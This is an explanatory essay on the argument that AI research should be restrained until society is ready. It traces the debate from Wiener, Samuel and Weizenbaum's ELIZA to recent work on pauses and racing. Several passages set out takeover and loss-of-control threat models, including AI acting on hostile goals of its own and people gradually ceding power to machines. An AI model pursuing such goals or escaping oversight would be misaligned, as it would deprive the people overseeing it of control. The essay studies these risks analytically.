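# Arguments that AI research should be restrained because society is not ready for it

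## What the argument claims

Some scientists and philosophers want to restrain AI research because they think society is not ready for it. Their objection is less about the machines than about the people and institutions that would own, run and trust them. The best-known advocate of this view is Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who made the case in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

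In this debate, *readiness* means having the judgement, morals, laws and institutions needed to use a technology without grave harm. *Restraint* means any deliberate holding back of AI research or use, such as a scientist turning down a project or a parliament forbidding machines to do certain tasks. Restraint also includes a slower pace of work and a moratorium or pause, which stops some research for a stated time or until a stated condition is met.

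Silk (2023), a philosopher of science, gives the idea in its barest form in the Prindle Institute's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, where he asks whether society is prepared to refuse certain research until social progress catches up with scientific progress. The head of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wrote in January 2026 that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to wield it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

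1. AI gives people, or will soon give them, the power to do grave harm, whether they mean to or not.
2. Using that power safely takes a certain level of readiness.
3. Society now has less readiness than that.
4. Restraint would keep the gap from growing, or would give people time to close it.
5. Restraint is feasible, and it costs less than the harm it prevents.

Therefore people should restrain AI, at least until society is ready.

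Many people accept the argument's first three steps but not its conclusion. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, hold that human morals evolved for bands of no more than about 150 people and cannot cope with nuclear weapons or climate change. They say this is no reason to halt all science and propose improving human morals instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts a century of technological development in less than a decade, much too fast for human decision-making, and concludes that people should start preparing now. Amodei, in his January essay, asked for limited rules while it becomes clear whether the evidence supports stronger ones.

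### How the argument can fail

The conclusion needs all five steps. A false one sinks the argument, though some other argument for restraint might survive.

The argument is about general AI systems that could give people the power to do grave harm. A program that can only play chess gives nobody that power, even if it beats every grandmaster, so it hardly matters whether its owners are wise. Amodei imagines an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, though he grants that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines. Nielsen (2024) argues more broadly that deeper understanding of the world brings technologies with ever more power both to improve it and to damage it. He applies this to genetic engineering and geoengineering as well, so anyone who wants to restrain AI in particular still has to show why AI is worse.

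A powerful technology may be safe for people who don't understand it if it has a dependable safeguard, as household electricity has in the circuit breaker. If developers could build an equally dependable safeguard into AI, only they would need much readiness. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that engineering can achieve this. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The paper lists five routes to catastrophe: AI with its own goals takes over; a person or group uses obedient AI to dominate the world; a state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI; a series of disruptions causes society to break down; or competition leads people to gradually hand over power to machines. Making AI do what its designers intend closes off only the first route. The others call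 for agreements, laws and changes in culture.

Society may already be ready for some AI. If a medicines regulator can test a diagnostic program as competently as it tests a drug, there is no reason to wait for that program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators for their hazards. It also notes that institutions can improve and still fall behind if AI capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling them. There is little measurement of readiness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores countries only on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems might come to feel, and places none above "Partially Prepared". The paper treats the low scores as unsurprising for so new a problem.

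Restraint narrows the gap between the readiness that AI demands and the readiness that society has only if society keeps becoming readier in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 10, the readiness demanded rises by 3 a year, and society's readiness rises by 1. After five years without restraint, the gap is 20. If a five-year pause stops the demand from rising while society's readiness keeps rising at its old rate, the gap shrinks to 5. But if people learn to handle AI only by living with it, the pause stops society's readiness from rising too, and the gap is still 10 when the pause ends, so the pause has kept the gap from growing but has not narrowed it.

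The philosopher Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar result about safety research in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks.) In his model, the longest worthwhile delays come when research lowers the risk at a moderate to slow rate. If research lowers the risk very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely lowers the risk, waiting achieves little. He also describes how a pause could make D jump. Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so when it ends, AI advances suddenly in a world that has had no practice with weaker systems.

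### Feasibility and cost

The last step contains two claims, and either can be false even if the other is true. If one country closes its laboratories and its rival does not, the less careful rival will still cause the harm.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual reasoning for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival will rush anyway, because it lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk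 from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then has reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to.

His example depends on a harm that falls on the racer too, but much of the harm in the readiness argument falls only on others. A ruler who uses AI to seize power over other people may benefit greatly, and the fear of catastrophe gives such a ruler no reason to stop.

A pause would also become harder to hold as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth in about four and a half. He concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably hold a pause for at least a few years, but that improving algorithms might well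 defeat one that lasted decades. States have given up a powerful technology before. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* mentions dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled voluntarily, but it also warns that restraining AI may be neither easy nor wise.

As for cost, Bostrom begins with the 170,000 people who die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of whom superintelligence might save. His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the figure is about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

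(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is startling, and most of it comes from the 1,400. If success brought 60 years instead, the same formula would put the limit at one in three. The calculation also counts only people now alive, and Bostrom leaves future generations to later work. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances, though Bostrom does favour, under many of his assumptions, a brief pause between building such a system and fully deploying it.

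A narrower restraint would sacrifice fewer of AI's benefits. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) sets out the case for a moratorium on creating conscious AI, partly on the grounds that people could still benefit from AI that is not conscious. Anyone who claims that restraint would sacrifice little therefore has to specify what it would stop.

### "Not yet" and "never"

Some advocates of restraint want to delay AI research until society is ready, while others think certain work would be wrong at any time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. Weizenbaum objected to ever giving computers certain decisions, because he expected no improvement in society or in the machines to make it right.

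Proof that laws and public judgement had caught up would defeat the claim that AI research should not proceed yet, but not the claim that it should never proceed. A temporary lack of readiness cannot support the second claim, so anyone who makes it must show that the research is wrong in itself or that no amount of readiness would be enough.

In practice, a delay can be hard to distinguish from a permanent ban. A delay until society is ready may never end if nobody defines readiness, whereas a delay to a fixed date ends then even if society isn't ready. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban. Conversely, he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

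### Research and use

A government can forbid certain uses of AI without restricting research. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a strategy of this sort, in which the United States would show that it will not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations, but American research could continue. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, want a ban that covers research into better algorithms. One position in between is differential technological development, which Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) describes as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that make people safer.

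Restricting the use of AI is a milder demand than restricting research, and people can easily reverse it if it proves mistaken. But enforcing it requires someone to watch many users and judge many cases, and society lacks the capacity to do this if it is as unready as the argument claims. A ban on the most advanced research would require watching fewer people, but it would prevent harmless uses along with harmful ones.

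### Who is unready

"Society is not ready" can refer to different groups. It may mean that the public is prone to misjudging AI, by holding wrong beliefs about what a machine understands or how far to trust it, or by making bad decisions based on those beliefs. It may also mean that officials are not ready. Amodei complained in January 2026 that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied that AI carried any risks.

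Institutions may also be at fault, even when the people in them are able and well informed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that democratic lawmaking takes time, especially if the public deliberates first, and that a race encourages developers to keep secrets the public would need to know. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the American rollout of COVID vaccines, which the regulator's slow schedules reportedly delayed despite efforts to hurry. According to the paper, AI advisers could help a great deal, but the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still set the limit.

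The unready people may be the developers themselves. Silk asks whether a small group with a financial interest should dictate the course of AI while the rest of society bears the harm. Some writers apply the argument to everybody. Andersson (2014), in *Moral enhancement won't work*, quotes Persson and Savulescu as saying that human beings by nature lack the moral psychology for the problems they now face, and Fasulo (2020), in *On the Construction of Artificial Moral Agents*, directs his objection at "humanity, as it stands today".

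It matters which kind of unreadiness the argument means, because each would take a different amount of time to fix. A legislature might pass a good law within a few years, which is about as long as Carlsmith expects a pause to hold. Savulescu and Persson remark that moral education has had only modest success over a couple of thousand years. If humanity has to improve morally first, no pause that anyone thinks feasible is nearly long enough, and waiting until society is ready would mean waiting almost forever.

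Savulescu and Persson also face what they call the bootstrapping problem, which is that the people who need moral improvement would have to develop and choose it themselves. Restraint has a similar problem, since the officials and institutions that are unready to govern AI would have to design and enforce the pause. This does not defeat the argument, because forbidding something is simpler than managing it well. But Bostrom lists several ways to mishandle a pause, including rules that add paperwork without reducing risk and a national security exemption that moves the work into the military.

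### Two neighbouring arguments

The readiness argument is different from the claim that machines cannot think, though people often confuse the two. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for instance, argued that programs which follow formal rules could not capture the informal know-how on which human skill depends. None of the readiness argument's five steps depends on such a claim, because great harm can come from trusting a machine as though it understood when it does not, or from foolish use of a machine that thinks very well. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of notes on Weizenbaum's book, makes clear that he attacked the use of AI in some situations but did not deny that AI was possible. Yet he comes near the other argument when he writes that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", as quoted in Today in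 Science History's *Science Quotes by Joseph Weizenbaum*. That claim is about machines and would hold however wise a society was.

The other related argument is that machines will escape human control whatever society does. An article in Scientific American asserts that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. It relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that people can neither understand how AI works now nor predict what it will do. If he is right, society's readiness makes no difference, because even a wise and well-governed society would lose control of AI and so should never build it. Amodei and Carlsmith both treat whether AI can be controlled as an open question.

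The argument that society is not ready for AI overlaps with the argument that AI may be uncontrollable, because it is an open question whether researchers can solve the problem of control. Amodei frames his whole essay around humanity's maturity, but the first of his five risks is that AI systems act on hostile goals of their own, while the next two are that people misuse obedient systems to destroy or to seize power. Carlsmith writes mainly about loss of control, and his reason for restraint is that safety research takes time. If researchers can solve control given enough years, then a society that builds superintelligence before they do is not ready for it, and Carlsmith's case is an argument for waiting. Sterri and Skjelbred judge that reliable control, if researchers could achieve it, would be far preferable to a blanket ban on research into powerful AI.

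## Wiener's warnings and Samuel's reply, 1947 to 1964

Norbert Wiener feared that people would misuse machines and lose control of them. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. During the Second World War he developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body. Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, which *The Atlantic Monthly* printed that January.

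Wiener's refusal did little to keep the paper from the company, because it belonged to the government and he admitted that anyone who tried hard enough could get it there. He wanted to raise the moral question in public so that other scientists could decide what they would do if they received such a request. He also said he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

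Wiener wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He thought that spreading information about a weapon "in the present state of our civilization" made it practically certain that someone would use it. That phrase suggests that a better civilization might be fit to have such information. He objected more firmly to missiles themselves, which he said could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He could not conceive of a situation in which they would do any good.

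Wiener also did not want the army to decide what scientists could tell each other. He expected that wartime secrecy, if it continued in peacetime, would make scientists wholly irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He would accept censorship only if he took part in it.

The Trotskyist writer Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that his critics had lower morals and more consistent logic. Wiener soon conceded much of this. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, a passage from his book *Cybernetics*, argued that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, because trying would only leave the field to the most irresponsible engineers. He thought the best they could do was explain to the public where the work was heading and keep their own efforts far from war and exploitation. His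 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), describes his move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity".

### Machines that outrun their owners

By 1960 Wiener was writing about machines that learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He thought people who believed this also assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

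He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a fast machine can finish its task long before they understand how it went about it, and by then their criticism is useless. A driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall. People's understanding of a machine therefore has to keep pace with its performance. (Joseph Weizenbaum quoted this passage in 1972 and thought it already described the huge programs on which the military relied.)

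Wiener's main example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple game-playing program scores every legal move on features such as the number of pieces a player has, how freely they can move and how many squares they command. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to favour the features associated with winning.

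In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives the example of a game-playing program whose weights for command, mobility and pieces change from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. The effect can be shown with invented scores, in which one move rates 3, 1 and 0 on these features and another rates 1, 3 and 3. The second move scores higher under the old weights, 33 to 31, but the first scores higher under the new ones, 33 to 25. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose either move.

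Wiener reported that Samuel's checkers program could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of training, and so had escaped its maker's "completely effective control". The feat was less impressive than it sounds, because Samuel was no checkers expert and could beat the program again with more practice, as Wiener acknowledged in his book. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement for its day but says it never lived up to its billing. Still, Wiener's point requires only that Samuel could not foresee how his program would play, and the fact that he lost to it suggests he could not.

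### Getting what one asked for

Victory is much harder to define in war than in checkers, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Wiener thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game with rules that define victory, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might win under them but sacrifice the country's survival.

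Wiener found the same danger in tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father gets the money he asked for, but he had not thought to add that his son must live.

People usually avoid such disasters by watching what happens and correcting course, which requires information as well as a means of stopping. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about his position. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum output may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full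 of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that when people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This connects the problem of control to the problem of readiness, because the machine follows its instructions and the disaster comes from people who did not know what they wanted or could not express it.

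Wiener ended the article by describing science as a process so slow that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life. A scientist sees only a small part of where the work is leading. Wiener therefore rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. He asked people to imagine the consequences as fully as they could, but did not propose a moratorium or say how much slower they should go.

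### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He said anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

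Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in is true in the sense that a program and its data determine what the machine does. But the programmer may not know beforehand what that will be, as Samuel's losses to his own checkers program show. Wiener's warning required only this ignorance, not a machine with a will. The bottle factory in his example ruins its owner because it has no purpose except the one he gave it.

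Samuel's reply is more effective against Wiener's comparison, in the same article, of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves, who must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. Wiener wrote that as machines improved, the world came closer to the rule of machines that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had foretold. But a slave has wishes of his own, which he may pursue against his master's. Wiener showed that a learning program can surprise its maker, but surprising behavior is not evidence that the program wants anything.

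If a machine's intentions are always the programmer's, then people are responsible for what it does. Wiener could accept this, because he was worried about how those people would use machines. In 1949 he wrote an essay for *The New York Times* that never appeared and lay in an archive until 2012 (dusan, 2013, *Norbert Wiener*). In a passage quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he warned that people with the power to realise their wishes are "more likely to use it stupidly than to use it intelligently". Samuel's argument gives no reason to think better of them, but it suggests training and supervising programmers instead of holding back their machines. To defend restraint against him, a critic would have to show that programmers cannot learn to specify goals well enough or soon enough.

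Samuel's own view of people was close to Wiener's. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) complained that those who shared Wiener's later fears were blaming the computer "for man's failings". Yet he endorsed the earlier paper's conclusion that machines endanger humanity only by embodying human stupidity and shortcomings. He also thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. That record is evidence against anyone who expected disaster by 1981, but Wiener had set no date. Success with ordinary data processing is also weak evidence about the safety of a machine that decides when to start a nuclear war.

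### What *God and Golem, Inc.* changed

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI was no threat to man and that some difficult problems "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". Two years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave much more attention to the people who delegate to machines. He agreed that, in one sense, a designer has built in everything a learning machine does, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of it.

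Wiener also defended research more firmly than before. He wrote that the study of automata is a legitimate part of human curiosity, and that setting fixed limits to curiosity dulls the mind. But he condemned the motives of some of the people who wanted automation, whom he called "gadget worshipers". He described them as impatient with human unpredictability and delighted to find a subordinate that never answers back. He suspected that many of them also wanted to escape responsibility, and compared them to members of a firing squad, some of whom receive blanks so that none has to know who fired a fatal shot. He predicted that the official who starts the next atomic war would soothe his conscience in the same way.

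Wiener's claim that some people use machines to avoid feeling responsible is a stronger answer to Samuel than any argument about the originality of machines. Samuel may be right that people remain responsible for what their machines do, but people who want to avoid feeling responsible are likely to check the results less carefully. Wiener admitted that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case, so his claim is a conjecture about psychology.

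The book also contains his plainest statement of the readiness argument. Wiener wrote that "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". When people had a poor idea of what they wanted, it did less harm because they lacked the means to carry it out. As machines remove that limit, the same folly does more harm.

Wiener doubted that safety devices could replace judgement. A fail-safe design makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself of water instead of exploding. Engineers can build one only for a danger they already understand, and only a careful study of society might reveal some of the unrecognised dangers in time. Nuclear war was a special difficulty because nobody had lived through a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts on it.

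Wiener proposed that people and machines share ordinary work. A translation program could offer several versions of each sentence and let a skilled translator choose among them. A medical program could pick out signs that might help a doctor, who would still make the diagnosis. He expected that a medical program working alone under a fixed policy would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths. His proposal restricts how machines are used but leaves researchers free to improve them.

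### Cultural lag

Wiener also argued in the book that every generation or so, people must reassess what science contributes to social stability. He criticised both Marxists and believers in free enterprise for trying to make the ideas of an earlier industrial age permanent. If he was right, society cannot become ready for AI once and for all, so a proposal to delay research until society is ready would need a more exact goal.

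The American sociologist William Ogburn had described the slowness of institutions in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He distinguished material culture, such as tools and factories, from what he called adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture often changes first, and Ogburn called the delay before adaptive culture catches up "cultural lag". One of his main examples was industrial accidents in the United States. Factory machinery injured many workers in the late nineteenth century, but the law still generally required an injured worker to prove that the employer was at fault. Most states did not remove that requirement until they adopted compensation laws in the 1910s.

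Ogburn's cultural lag lasts for decades, whereas the delay that concerned Wiener may arise within a single task, when a machine acts faster than its operator can respond. Both delays can occur together. For example, an official may be unable to interrupt a machine in time because no legislature has yet required its makers to allow for interruption. Cultural lag supports the claim that society is unready for a new technology, but it does not show how long society will remain unready or whether slowing the technology is better than speeding up the law.

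The compensation laws even give some support to the opponents of restraint, since legislators acted after long experience of factories and the injuries they caused. If the factories had stayed closed until the law was ready, legislators would have had little evidence of what the law needed to be. But a society can learn this way only if it survives its accidents, and Wiener's main example was a machine that might start a nuclear war.

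## ELIZA and what Weizenbaum concluded from it, 1966 to 1972

Joseph Weizenbaum, who came to MIT in 1963, began to worry about computers because of a program whose workings anyone could follow. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described the program, which held typed conversations in English, and reported that some users were very hard to convince that it was not human.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA to be a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, rather than a companion. But he already knew that simple programs could fool people. In a 1962 article quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they took to catch on.

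### How ELIZA works

ELIZA contained only general instructions for matching and rearranging text. Its replies came from a separate set of rules called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

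A script consists mainly of keywords, some of which have a rank. The program picks the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, looks for a pattern listed under that keyword that fits the sentence, and builds a reply from a template. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so the program asks who in particular the user is thinking of.

In the script that Weizenbaum printed in *ELIZA*, a reader can trace a reply by hand. One user in his sample conversation typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program handles the sentence as follows:

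1. It finds no keyword before the comma, so it deletes "Well".
2. It finds the keyword "my", which has rank 2, and changes it to "your". It also changes "me" to "you". The text is now "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It tries the first pattern listed under "my", which requires a family word, such as "mother" or "brother", somewhere after "your". The script does not list "boyfriend" as a family word, so the pattern fails.
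4. It tries the second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. This pattern fits and splits the text into three parts: nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
5. It takes the first template under that pattern, (YOUR 3), which means the word "your" followed by the third part, and prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

The script does not contain the word "boyfriend." If the user had typed "My flurb made me come here," the program would have replied, "Your flurb made you come here."

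When "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program also makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it. Much later in the sample conversation, the user typed the single word "Bullies", which contains no keyword, so the program printed its oldest stored reply. The reply asked whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. A reader may mistake this for an insight into her relationships.

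Weizenbaum wrote that the largest set of keywords he had tried contained about 50. Other programmers could rebuild ELIZA from his description. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Bernie Cosell wrote a version without seeing the original code, and a later one by Jeff Shrager was only 250 lines long.

### Three reactions

*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum's 1976 book, lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked him. People wanted private conversations with it, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed that it had solved the problem of understanding natural language. The evidence is stronger for some of these reactions than for others.

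Weizenbaum first published the story about privacy in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). He wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. He is the only known witness, and the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) could not establish who she was. His broader claim, that people quickly became deeply involved with the program, comes from his 1976 book.

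The Eliza Archaeology project also found that someone had tidied the sample conversation before publication. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version she hopes to get along with her mother. Later writers have often assumed that this user was the secretary, but nobody has shown that she was.

The proposal for automated therapy is better documented. Weizenbaum reported in a 1967 paper that Kenneth Colby, a practising psychoanalyst, had proposed using conversational programs with real patients. Since Weizenbaum named him in a leading computing journal, Colby could easily have corrected him. However, Weizenbaum mentioned no other psychiatrist in the paper. He also expressed no shock at the proposal, and his moral objection to it came later. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, that the technique might conceivably lead to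 therapeutic developments, and that technical problems would delay Colby's plan for a very long time.

Weizenbaum's later account is the only source for the third reaction, the belief that ELIZA had solved language understanding. Neither of his 1960s papers names anyone who believed this. In 1966 he did write that few programs needed explaining more than ELIZA did, which suggests that people were overrating it. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of machine understanding was "not yet solved".

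Weizenbaum may have added to the confusion himself. In his 1967 paper, he argued that nobody ever understands another person completely, so understanding always means understanding well enough for some purpose. He concluded that his newer programs had understood what people told them by that standard. A hasty reader could easily have mistaken this for the general claim that he rejected.

### What the anecdotes support

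Weizenbaum concluded from these reactions that very short exposure to a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The remark comes from his 1976 book, although *The Limits of Computation* dates it to 1967. In his papers of the 1960s, he wrote more mildly of an illusion of understanding.

People now use the term *ELIZA effect* for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of how it converses. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits Weizenbaum with the term, but the Eliza Archaeology project says others coined it later.

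The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion. She wanted privacy from Weizenbaum, who was standing nearby while the machine printed her words on paper. A diarist may want the same privacy without imagining that the diary understands. But her request does show that she was typing something personal, even though she knew what the program was. This casts some doubt on the hope Weizenbaum expressed at the start of his 1966 paper, that a program loses its magic once someone explains how it works.

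Other users had instructions that make their behaviour hard to interpret. According to the 1967 paper, new users were told to imagine that they had a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never leave that role. Someone who then confided in the program may have believed in it or may only have been following the instructions. Weizenbaum noticed that the replies got worse very quickly when a user stepped out of the role, and he thought people would give up the illusion if they had to make too many excuses for the program.

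The users who could not be persuaded that ELIZA was a program are better evidence, because they kept a false belief after being corrected. But Weizenbaum did not report how many there were, what they had been doing or how long they kept believing it. Gardner Quarton, a Harvard psychiatrist who worked with Weizenbaum, co-wrote a 1967 study of typed conversations with a computer, but Weizenbaum relied on his own observations in the passage about delusional thinking.

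Weizenbaum's stories show that a crude program can mislead some people and draw personal confessions from others. They don't show how common either reaction is, which experimenters have since studied. No one in the stories made a harmful decision because of ELIZA. Weizenbaum needed another argument to get from a user who feels understood to a general who trusts a computer with a war.

In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that someone had to judge how far to believe it. He saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could seem to understand, because it might then also seem to have judgement worth trusting.

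At the time, Weizenbaum saw better design as the remedy. He wanted ELIZA to reveal its misunderstandings instead of hiding them, and the 1967 version partly did so. When a user asked for the area of a ball, it asked whether it should treat the ball as a circle. When the user said no, it suggested a sphere. Neither paper proposed restraining research.

### Asking whether a system is needed

By 1972 Weizenbaum no longer thought better design was enough. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an article in *Science*, begins by mocking the usual essay on the subject, which praises computers, admits some dangers, promises technical fixes and ends with a plea for more computer research. Weizenbaum thought computers had so far changed society much less than the press supposed. Airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals, for instance, served a small and mostly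 affluent part of society.

Weizenbaum expected the indirect effects to be far more important. His example was the microscope, which appeared when people commonly thought disease was God's punishment. It let them see microorganisms, which led towards the germ theory of disease and helped to weaken the authority of the Church. He wrote that nobody in the mid-seventeenth century could have foreseen these effects, though he did not attribute them to the microscope alone.

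Weizenbaum thought the computer's most important effect might be on people's image of themselves. He was alarmed at how eagerly some scholars took modest successes in AI as proof that a human being is a kind of machine. A program can imitate behaviour without explaining it. Colby had by then published a computer model of paranoia, and Weizenbaum replied that a plain typewriter in some sense mirrors the behaviour of an autistic child, because it does not answer questions, but nobody learns anything about autism from it.

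The microscope is an odd example for a critic of technology like Weizenbaum, because most people are glad it led to the germ theory of disease. It supports his claim that an invention's indirect effects can be very large, but if those effects are unforeseeable, nobody can tell whether holding back an invention will prevent a disaster or a great benefit.

Weizenbaum also complained that people had let technology determine which questions they asked. He thought sensible people saw that large data banks threatened them, but asked "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?" where a simple man might ask "Do we need these things?" They also asked whether a system would work when he thought they should have asked whether it was good.

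The case for restraint is stronger when people ask whether they need a data bank before they ask how to make it safe. An engineer who is asked to make one safe has already accepted that it will exist. If people first decide that they don't need it, they lose little by giving it up and have no reason to wait for proof that it is dangerous. Weizenbaum did not explain, though, how to decide what society needs or who should decide. Need is also hard to judge in advance, since few people needed a microscope before they had seen what it could do.

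### Programs that nobody understands

Weizenbaum's most concrete argument is about large programs that governments and armies relied on. He contrasted them with two programs he admired, Dendral for chemistry and Mathlab for applied mathematics, which both rested on explicit theories. A user who rejects an answer from Mathlab must either suspect a programming error or disagree with a particular piece of mathematics, and can argue about it with other people.

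Other programs had no such theory behind them and were patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked. Weizenbaum had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams often wrote such programs over many years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. By then, no single person or small team understood how the whole program worked.

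Weizenbaum saw two consequences of relying on programs that nobody understands. Officials make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and nobody dares to change those rules, because a substantial change will very probably break the program. He pointed out that users already disliked the operating systems of certain large computers but could neither change them much nor do without them. An awkward operating system is only a nuisance, but a war-planning system that its users cannot correct or abandon is much worse.

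Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning about machines that people understand too late. Wiener's main example was a program that learned, but in Weizenbaum's account the program need not learn or be especially clever. Ordinary people write every line of it, and understanding is lost because the program grows and its authors move on.

This also complicates Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener that a machine's intentions are always those of its programmer. A program that hundreds of people have patched over ten years may have no programmer whose intentions it carries out. Weizenbaum wrote that such systems have no authors, and that "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says.'" When his father settled an argument by telling him "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine the person who wrote it and disagree.

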